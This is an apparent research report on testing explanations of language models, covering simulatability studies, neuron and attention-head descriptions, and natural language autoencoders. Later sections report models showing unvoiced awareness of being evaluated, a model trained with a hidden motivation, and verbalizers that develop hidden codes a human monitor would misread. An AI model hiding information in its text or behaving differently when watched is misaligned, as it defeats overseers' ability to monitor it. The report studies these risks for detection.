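Most answers from language models are longer than a yes or a no, and no explanation could let a reader predict the exact wording of an essay. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked only whether an answer would contain what the explanation led a reader to expect. For example, if the explanation is that a model's news summaries include the key event and any important quotations, a reader can check whether its summary of another article includes them. Precision is the share of expected items that appear in the answer.

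In the human evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. The researchers suggest that models are better at describing general skills than decisions that rely on detailed knowledge. But they had told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, and almost any competent summary mentions the key event. The study has no baseline without explanations, so it doesn't show how well a reader could have predicted the summaries anyway. The medical figures are also uncertain, because the program that split explanations into separate items did so correctly for only 57% of them.

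A more flexible approach is to ask about one behaviour at a time. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search models' responses to real users' requests for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the request to find out what had caused the behaviour.

One of their examples is itself a failure to explain code. Gemma 3 27B had to describe a script containing this JavaScript function:

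```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, and in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, so the original names had apparently caused the errors.

A predictor can then be asked whether renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs. The researchers counted the answer as yes if an edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as no if it changed the rate by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Repeating each request 30 times also averages out much of the randomness that limited Mayne and colleagues' scores.

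Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. On the questions in their study, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. In Mayne and colleagues' study, even the stronger predictors gained from explanations on average. The choice of cases may account for some of the difference. A model that gives ordinary reasons for an ordinary decision about a patient will often be right. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising, and ordinary reasons are least likely to be right in such cases.

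They also found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model's behaviour was as easy for the other model to predict as for the model itself. This is a reason to be cautious about the small self-knowledge effect that Mayne and colleagues found, though it doesn't directly contradict their result, because they compared written explanations and mostly used larger models.

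If simulatability is a good measure, developers could train models to score well on it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict its answers to altered questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this raised scores by 35 points when the alteration was a planted hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer B, but by only 2 points on more general questions. Improvement on one kind of alteration may therefore be weak evidence of improvement on others.

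### Turning an explanation into a program

In all these tests, the reader uses judgement to make each prediction. In code-generation grading, the reader's work ends once the code is written, and a computer does the rest. A tester could treat some model explanations the same way, at least when the model is making a yes-or-no decision about a record with fixed features. The program below is an illustration written for this report, based on a real explanation that Mayne and colleagues reproduce.

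Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. She was a white woman aged 25 to 54 who had never married, had a vocational associate degree, and worked full-time as an executive manager. The model answered yes. It gave her occupation as the dominant factor, described full-time work as essential, and said her age suggested enough experience. It counted her sex and education against her. One might turn that into a points system:

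```python
def over_50k(person):
    score = 0
    if person["job"] == "executive":
        score += 3
    if person["hours"] == "full-time":
        score += 1
    if person["age"] == "25-54":
        score += 1
    if person["sex"] == "female":
        score -= 1
    if person["education"] == "vocational":
        score -= 1
    return score >= 3
```

The explanation doesn't say how many points anything is worth, so it fits equally well if the job counts for 4 instead of 3. Running both versions on four people gives:

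| Person | Job worth 3 | Job worth 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original woman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but Black and divorced | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same as the original, but part-time | No | Yes | Unknown |
| A male surgeon aged 25–54 with a doctorate, full-time | No | No | Unknown |

The wrong prediction in the second row comes from a fault in the explanation rather than from careless reading. Both programs answer yes because the explanation never mentions race or marital status, yet the model changed its answer when those two features changed. It is unclear whether race, marital status or both made the difference, or whether the model would have answered differently on another attempt.

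Because the explanation doesn't state any weights, whether the part-time executive passes depends on a number the programmer made up. A third programmer might take "essential" literally and reject everyone who works part-time, whatever their job. All three programs are fair readings of the explanation.

The program mishandles the surgeon because it treats an explanation of one case as a general rule. Claude had no reason to mention surgeons when explaining its answer about an executive, so the program gives the surgeon's job no points. Yet Claude would very probably say that he earned more than $50,000, and a human reader would predict that answer from general knowledge. A better program would return "unknown" for any job that the explanation doesn't cover. The tester could then report the share of cases the program answers and how often those answers are right, much as Chen and colleagues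 report generality alongside precision.

Despite these failures, the program has an advantage over a predictor. Once written, it applies only the rules in its code, so it gives the same answer every time, and anyone can compare those rules with the explanation. Writing the program still takes judgement. A language model that wrote it might add a line awarding points to surgeons based on what surgeons earn, but readers could see the extra line, whereas a predictor can use the same information without leaving any trace.

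The controls from code-generation grading would still apply. The tester could have a language model write one program from the explanation and another from the question and answer alone, then count only how much better the first predicts the model's answers. The tester could also have the language model write several programs from the same explanation. If those programs give different answers for a case, such as the part-time executive, the explanation probably doesn't determine the answer.

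A tester could also choose the weights that best match the model's answers to many other questions. Established methods such as LIME and SHAP similarly fit a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour around a given input. The program would predict better, but some of its accuracy would come from the extra answers rather than the explanation.

#### Stated weights and written principles

Another way to get the weights is to ask the model for them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices, then asked the models what those weights were. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Versions without this training were given the same choices, and the weights they reported barely correlated with the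 trained models' weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not just naming weights that sounded sensible.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. A program that used the reported weights would often misjudge how two attributes trade off. Further training on examples of accurate reports improved the correlation, but the researchers leave open whether the models were introspecting.

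*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) avoids the problem of explanations that cover only one case by looking for general principles behind a set of judgements about which of two responses is better. A language model proposes principles that might explain the judgements, and the method groups similar ones. It then tests how well each principle helps a language model reproduce the judgements, and keeps the best ones. The score for the final list is the percentage of judgements that a model using it reproduces.

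This is a regeneration test of a general rule, which can also be applied to pairs of responses that nobody has judged yet. But the principles are in English, so a language model has to interpret them for each pair. If one principle favours helpful answers, the model has to decide which answer is more helpful, and it might have preferred that answer without any principles. The percentage of judgements reproduced is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many the same model would reproduce when given no principles.

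## Rebuilding neurons and attention heads from descriptions and programs

A whole model is hard to predict because so much of it can affect each answer. A single neuron or attention head does much less, and researchers can record exactly what it outputs on any text. They can also replace an attention head with a program and run the model to see whether it still works, which is the closest interpretability research comes to regenerating a function from a student's answer.

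### Predicting a neuron's activity

A neuron in a language model computes one number, called its activity, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If its activity is high on "1959" and "1987" and low elsewhere, a researcher might describe the neuron as responding to years.

A model has too many neurons for people to describe one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both describing the neurons and checking the descriptions. GPT-4 read passages of text alongside a neuron's activity on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A second model, the simulator, predicted the activity on each token from that description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if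 they are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale, so the simulator's predictions don't have to match the size of the actual activity.

The OpenAI team applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. They also pointed out that the descriptions cover only which text goes with high activity, not what that activity does later in the network. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences, and the description "responds to full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

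### Errors in the highest-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active.

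The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text on which the neurons were active (recall). One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The standard was strict, because any activity above zero counted, but these were the best-scoring 0.6% of descriptions. Among them, higher scores were not associated with greater accuracy.

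The choice of test passages explains how a wrong description can score so well. For each neuron, Bills and colleagues used five passages on which it was most active and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The simulator will make a mistake only if a passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score. As with lists like [0, 1, 2] in the classroom, the test inputs leave out the cases that would reveal the error.

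Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If its "year" neurons carry the year, replacing their activity with the values they had when the model read "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so choosing by description had overlooked better candidates.

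The descriptions are only part of the problem. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted, which suggests that the model spreads this information over many neurons. If so, even a perfect description of one neuron might explain little of what the model does.

### Measures and baselines for descriptions

Since then, researchers have tried to work out which scores to trust. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of pets, tested on pictures of various animals. Someone who checks only the pictures that activate the neuron will score "animal" as highly as "pet", because every one of those pictures shows an animal. "Dog" will also score as highly as "pet" if the only check is whether the neuron responds to what the description covers. A good measure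 has to penalise descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow.

They tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of the correct labels, or by adding as many wrong ones as there were correct ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed reliably. Correlation passed when the inputs were an ordinary random sample, but failed when half of them were the inputs that most activated the neuron, as in Bills and colleagues' method. With that sampling, adding the wrong labels lowered the score for only about 60% of real neurons, compared with more than 99% under ordinary sampling. This fits what Huang and colleagues found, since a score that barely falls when an explanation is too broad would not rule out "year 2000 and 2001".

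Bills and colleagues' scores also have no built-in equivalent of the no-explanation baseline. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, supplied one for 400 of the GPT-2 neurons. Predictions that GPT-4 made from the descriptions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activity. OpenAI's data files list each neuron's five most active passages first, and a rule that predicts high activity throughout those five and none elsewhere scores 0.227 without using the description. GPT-4 did not see that order, so it could not have used the same rule. But a score of 0.160 is little evidence that a description predicts activity on individual tokens, because knowing only which passages are active is enough to score higher.

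A fairer baseline is to give the simulator a description of a different neuron. When Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers, Jev's average score on the same 400 neurons fell from 0.197 to 0.017. The descriptions therefore contain information about the neurons they describe, even though the scores are low.

Much of this work has moved from neurons to features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, identified by a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Features are often tested by fuzzing, which needs less computation. A language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the feature's description. Chen found that in one large public collection, passages on which the feature was inactive usually had more marks. A rule that only counted marks, using one number from the way the test was built, was 96.9% accurate,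 while the language models that read the descriptions were 83.8% accurate. One of those models did just as well after Chen removed the difference in marks, so it had apparently not relied on it. Chen's results show that the level of a score can't be taken at face value, but not that published rankings of features are wrong.

A description can also be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from networks whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These networks can't do anything useful, yet in many settings the descriptions of their features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained networks. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one particular token, a pattern that is easy to describe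 correctly. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the parts of a network that matter.

### FIND and functions with known code

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a poor description or a poor test. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by writing more than 2,000 functions themselves and asking AI agents to describe them. An agent could run a function on any inputs but could not see its code, whereas a student sees the code and has to work out the behaviour.

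For functions on numbers and strings, the agent also had to write Python code that behaved like the original, and the researchers graded this code by running it. On strings, they checked for exact matches on ten test inputs. On numbers, they compared the original function f with the agent's version g by calculating a normalized error,

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E is the average over x from −128 to 128. The agent succeeded if the error was below 0.1.

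Some of the functions behave differently within a short interval, and code that misses the interval can still pass that threshold. Suppose a function returns x everywhere except between 40 and 50, where it returns 0. An agent that writes `return x` has an error of about 0.015 and passes easily. The instructions asked agents to report such intervals, but the code's score alone would not show that an agent had missed one.

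To grade written descriptions, the researchers instead gave a language model the description and three input-output pairs, one from the function and two from other functions, and asked it to choose the pair that matched the description. The model did this for ten sets of pairs.

The best agent used GPT-4 and failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On string functions, it scored 23% when the researchers ran its code and 82% when they matched its descriptions to examples. Some of that gap may come from correct descriptions that the agent turned into faulty code, but the matching test is also much easier. One type of function reverses a word and then replaces a letter, turning "apple" into "elppb". The description "reverses the word" is incomplete but enough to pick "elppb" over an unrelated output such as "APPLE". Code that only reverses the word returns "elppa" and fails. Guessing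 at random would score 33% on the matching test, which is what the weakest agents scored.

#### Work since FIND

These results are three years old and are weak evidence of what current agents can do. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) studied how models use their evidence on similar problems. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten randomly chosen examples, but kept improving when it could choose its own inputs. It did worse when it only read the results of inputs chosen earlier, so part of the benefit came from doing the choosing. For programs, a language model scored each written description by comparing it with the correct one, so these scores don't show whether anyone could rebuild the program from the description.

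In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild digital circuits that they can test only through inputs and outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded fully in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20, typically after four to six hours. These success rates are not comparable with those for FIND's functions because the tasks differ, but recovering a hidden mechanism from its behaviour is still difficult for strong models.

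For parts of real networks, the closest thing to an answer key is the descriptions human researchers have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments on attention heads and compared its descriptions with published ones. The descriptions often matched, but Claude could also recite the findings for one well-known set of heads, including each head's role, without running any experiments. This is another form of the credit problem, since a match may come from the describer's memory, just as a successful reconstruction may come from the reader's guesswork. Memory did not fully explain the matches, because Claude's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results.

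The reference labels used to grade explanations can also be wrong. Earlier work had labelled one head a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label doesn't specify how often this has to happen, so it is hard to say whether 42% refutes it.

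### Programs that imitate attention heads

A program makes a claim like "attends to the previous token" definite enough to score. This function produces the attention weights that a perfect previous-token head would have:

```python
def previous_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    weights = np.zeros((n, n))
    weights[0, 0] = 1
    for i in range(1, n):
        weights[i, i - 1] = 1
    return weights
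```

Each row holds the weights for one token. The first token has nothing before it, so it attends to itself.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, write such programs for every head in four models. For each head, they gave the language model example sentences with a summary of the head's weights, and it wrote a Python function to predict the weights on new sentences. They then showed it where its program had done best and worst, and let it revise the program once. This produced a library of 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150.

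#### Measuring the overlap

The researchers scored each program by how much its weights overlap with the head's. If A holds the real weights and Â the program's, the score is

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where both sums cover every pair of tokens. IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose that at the last word of "Lily saw a dog", the head puts 0.7 of its weight on "Lily", 0.1 on "saw" and 0.2 on "a", while the program puts everything on "Lily". The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 54%, even though the program placed 70% of the weight correctly.

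The researchers then searched the whole library for the program that best fitted each head, even if it had been written for another head. On simple stories not used to write the programs, the best programs had a mean overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. By the same arithmetic, these programs placed roughly 82% to 88% of the weight correctly. An appendix to the paper gives lower means for two of the models, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. The fourth model, BERT, was harder to imitate, perhaps because its heads can also attend to later words.

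The best programs easily beat baselines that spread attention evenly or put it on random tokens. But many heads in these models attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. A program that always chose the first token would probably do well on those heads, so it would have been a harder baseline to beat.

#### Running the model with programs inside it

Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. Each program supplied only the attention weights, and the rest of the head still determined what information to take from each token, so even a perfect program would explain only which tokens the head attends to.

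They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The paper reports that replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of "as low as" 16% across three models, which would be a rise from 10 to 11.6. They measured this on the same collection of stories that the programs came from, so the increase could be larger on more varied text.

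The wrong kind of attention pattern did far more damage. When the researchers gave each head a randomly chosen program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. The models clearly depend on these heads not attending to the wrong tokens, but it is less clear how much they depend on the heads doing anything useful.

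### When the best program belongs to another head

The program that best fitted a head had been written for a different head 95.8% of the time in GPT-2 and 99.9% of the time in TinyLlama. The table, which uses the appendix's figures, shows how much searching the library improved the overlap.

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 46% | 61% |
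| TinyLlama | 704 | 28% | 67% |

The 99.9% figure for TinyLlama means that a head's own program beat the other 703 for only about one of the 704 heads, which is what chance would give. GPT-2's programs did a little better, coming out best for about six of 144 heads, where chance would give one. Near-duplicates in the library could make these counts look worse than they are, because a program can lose narrowly to a close copy of itself. But narrow losses can't explain a rise from 28% to 67%.

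The language model's own accounts of individual TinyLlama heads were mostly poor, and much of the final accuracy came from trying hundreds of programs on each head. This is like collecting answers from a whole class and giving each student the mark for whichever one fits. The selected answer may be good, but it is poor evidence that the student understood the question.

A program's accuracy doesn't depend on which head prompted it, though. If 50 heads all attend to the previous token, the same program is right for all of them. But a program general enough to fit many heads may describe only their type and leave out what distinguishes each one. In Llama-3B, a few programs recur across nearly all layers, usually with only moderate overlap. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the library contains the right family of programs for most heads but can't capture the variations within it.

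Haklay and colleagues' work suggests a way to check whether those variations matter. They swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Heads that do the same job should be interchangeable, and in one well-studied case, heads with the same published role were closer to each other than to other heads. If the same program fits two heads best, but swapping the weights that control their attention disrupts the model, the program does not capture something about at least one of them.

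### Replacing a head compared with deleting it

A small rise in perplexity shows that a program is a good substitute for a head only if the head was doing something. Hayes and colleagues therefore also deleted the same heads in the same order, by setting their contribution to zero, as a baseline with no explanation. If deleting some heads raises perplexity by 20% and replacing them with programs raises it by 16%, the programs have avoided only 4 of those 20 percentage points.

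In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested, so the programs preserved something the models use. In TinyLlama, the damage from the two was indistinguishable until the researchers had replaced about a quarter of the heads. The paper's explanation is that the heads with the highest overlap are mostly attention sinks, which put nearly all their weight on the first token and add little to the result. These heads are the easiest to imitate and to do without, and the experiment replaced them first.

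A program that always attends to the first token may still be a correct account of an idle head, but the replacement test can't confirm it, because leaving the head out works just as well. Any replacement that doesn't interfere with the rest of the model will pass. The same problem arises when grading an explanation of a function that the rest of the program never calls.

The same problem weakens the paper's broadest claim, that the method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads. The claim relies on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, which the models answered about as well after programs had replaced that many heads. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, so the questions hardly test the programs in those two models. The perplexity results are better evidence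 for GPT-2, because programs beat deletion throughout.

A more informative experiment would start with the heads whose deletion does the most damage and report how much of that damage each program prevents. It could also give every head the same first-token program, to measure how much the more elaborate programs add.

### What code offers that prose does not

Huang and colleagues ended their study of neuron descriptions by recommending more formal explanations, such as programs, because English is often ambiguous. One description read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". A simulator has to choose an interpretation of such descriptions, and its score depends partly on whether that interpretation matches the neuron's behaviour.

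Writing a description as a program means answering these questions in advance. Someone who wrote the punctuation description as code would have to include the question mark or leave it out, so no reader would have to guess. Unlike a sentence, a program can also go directly into the network, which makes the comparison with deletion possible.

Even code can rely on outside knowledge. Hayes and colleagues let their programs use spaCy, a library that can analyse grammar with its own trained models. A program can call spaCy in one line to find the subject of a sentence. That line is easy to read, but it relies on what the library learned from a great deal of text, so part of the explanation is inside another neural network.

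A matching set of weights also doesn't show that the head finds the subject in the same way as the program does. The head computes its weights by multiplying lists of numbers, not by calling a grammar library, and it might use a simpler cue that usually picks out the same word.

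## Reconstructing an internal state from a text description

The numbers in an activation are harder to interpret than an attention head's weights. There can be thousands, and together they may reflect the text's topic, its tone, the likely next word and much else. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a way to describe activations in plain English and grade each description by regenerating the activation from it. The method works like round-trip correctness for code, with an activation in place of the program. Unlike in round-trip correctness, the describer and the reader are trained together to do well on the test.

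### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older idea, the autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is an English description. The process has three steps.

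1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer for one token.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of that model, gets a fixed instruction to describe an activation. The numbers in h take the place of the numbers that would normally represent one word of the instruction. The verbalizer then writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z without seeing h or the original text, and produces its own version of h.

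Training adjusts the two copies and leaves the original model alone. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, the quantity to minimise is

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²], with z drawn from V(h).

Here ‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers, and E is the average over many activations and the descriptions V might write. The reconstructor can learn directly from its errors, because the right answer, h, is known. Nobody knows the right description, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It tries out descriptions, and training makes those that led to closer reconstructions more likely.

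Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average gives an error of 0.5 and the trained pair an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The pairs trained on three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Like normalized simulatability gain, FVE expresses an improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, so it has a no-explanation baseline built in.

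The average activation is an easy baseline to beat, though. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder whose verbalizer saw the activations for 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average. That score is 80% of the possible improvement over the average activation, but only about 44% of the possible improvement over the copied text. Ordinary autoencoders quote much less, 2.8 tokens on average, but a score of 0.7 is still weak evidence that a description contains more information than the last few words of the text.

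### Keeping the text readable

Nothing in L favours English, so the two models could reconstruct activations very well using strings of nonsense, each standing for some direction in activation space. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote gibberish because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text degenerated while the FVE went up.

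Training now begins with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at a random point and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This stage alone gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement could still pull the verbalizer away from English, so the researchers also penalise it for drifting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, explains the penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word have moved from the ones it had after the supervised stage. In outline, the verbalizer's reward is

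−‖h − R(z)‖² − β · KL(V ‖ V₀),

where V₀ is the verbalizer as it was after that stage and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments). A string of nonsense would cost a lot in the second term, because V₀ would almost never have written it.

This keeps the text fluent, so fluency isn't evidence of accuracy. Claude wrote the starting descriptions from the passages, without access to the activations, so the verbalizer learns its way of describing a model's "thoughts" from another model's guesses.

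### Uses in testing Claude

The descriptions have nevertheless led researchers to findings they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the first obvious cue in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

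Researchers can also use the descriptions to look for suspicions that a model doesn't voice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified suggested that Claude knew it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a third test, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motivation. Without access to the model's training data, agents that could use the autoencoder identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, and agents with other tools did so in less than 3%.

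Those are real successes, though the last rate is low. In each case, evidence other than the reconstruction score confirmed the finding. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and corroborating them by other methods.

### Hidden codes

A description can be fluent English and still encode hidden information in its word order or choice of synonyms. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. These changes should have destroyed any information hidden this way, and so lowered the FVE much more if the reconstructor relied on it.

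A code based on the meanings of words would survive translation. Suppose the describer and the reconstructor had come to use "a Korean king" to mean any formal chronicle. A French translation of the description would still mention a Korean king, so the reconstructor would still decode it correctly, but a human reader would take the phrase literally and believe something false.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small artificial models. The texts came from fixed templates, so Dingeto knew which claims were true. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer exposed this wording. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%,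 while true claims kept their effect. One code took the place of a fact that the model had not yet read. Codes may form more easily in this artificial setting than in a large model with a drift penalty, but the swap is a better test than paraphrasing, for the same reason that a description of program code is safer when an unrelated model can use it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the reconstruction score can't rule out such a code. Let σ be any consistent, reversible relabelling of texts, such as one that exchanges "rewarded" and "penalized" wherever they occur. Have the verbalizer write σ(z) instead of z, and have the reconstructor undo the change before reading. Then

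R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z),

so every reconstruction is identical and so is the score, although anyone who takes the words at face value now believes the opposite of what they believed before. The supervised start and the drift penalty make an exchange this blatant unlikely. They do so by holding the verbalizer near its starting habits, and a high score adds no further assurance.

### False claims that training leaves in place

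Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the descriptions against the texts that the models had been reading. Many specific claims were false. For the couplet about a rabbit described below, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage on Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors usually stay close to the subject of the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training as the FVE rose.

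To test whether the reconstructor could identify false claims, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But the pattern was noisy, and the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

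Instead of deleting claims, Dingeto replaced specific ones with false alternatives, one at a time, in descriptions from a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The replacement noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, since the method misses many claims that do matter. Simple classifiers that read the activations directly also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject. Many of the details may never have been in the activation, in which case the verbalizer added them as filler. However, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about one other model, reports that replacing all the names and numbers at once did more damage than replacing all the themes, although most of those names and numbers were false.

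The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For a second, they asked Claude to make every statement in the starting descriptions false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each finished verbalizer's claims.

| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
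| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two look about equally good if judged only by FVE. This is probably because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even while inventing everything else. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training did remove some kinds of bad text. When Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, it disappeared within the first 12% of training. Because the sentence never varied, it gave the reconstructor no information and used up space in a description of limited length. A false claim that varies with the activation can be informative, so training does not select against it. Even in the normal autoencoder, the share of claims judged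 true fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The final figure is far below all three for Opus 4.6, so a larger model and more data probably help, but Opus 4.6's autoencoder had the lower FVE, at 0.61.

### Changing a description to change the model

Claims about the text can at least be checked against it. To test a claim about what the model is doing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor differently. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

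To test that, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference,

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original).

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model continue writing. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. A more demanding version replaced the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

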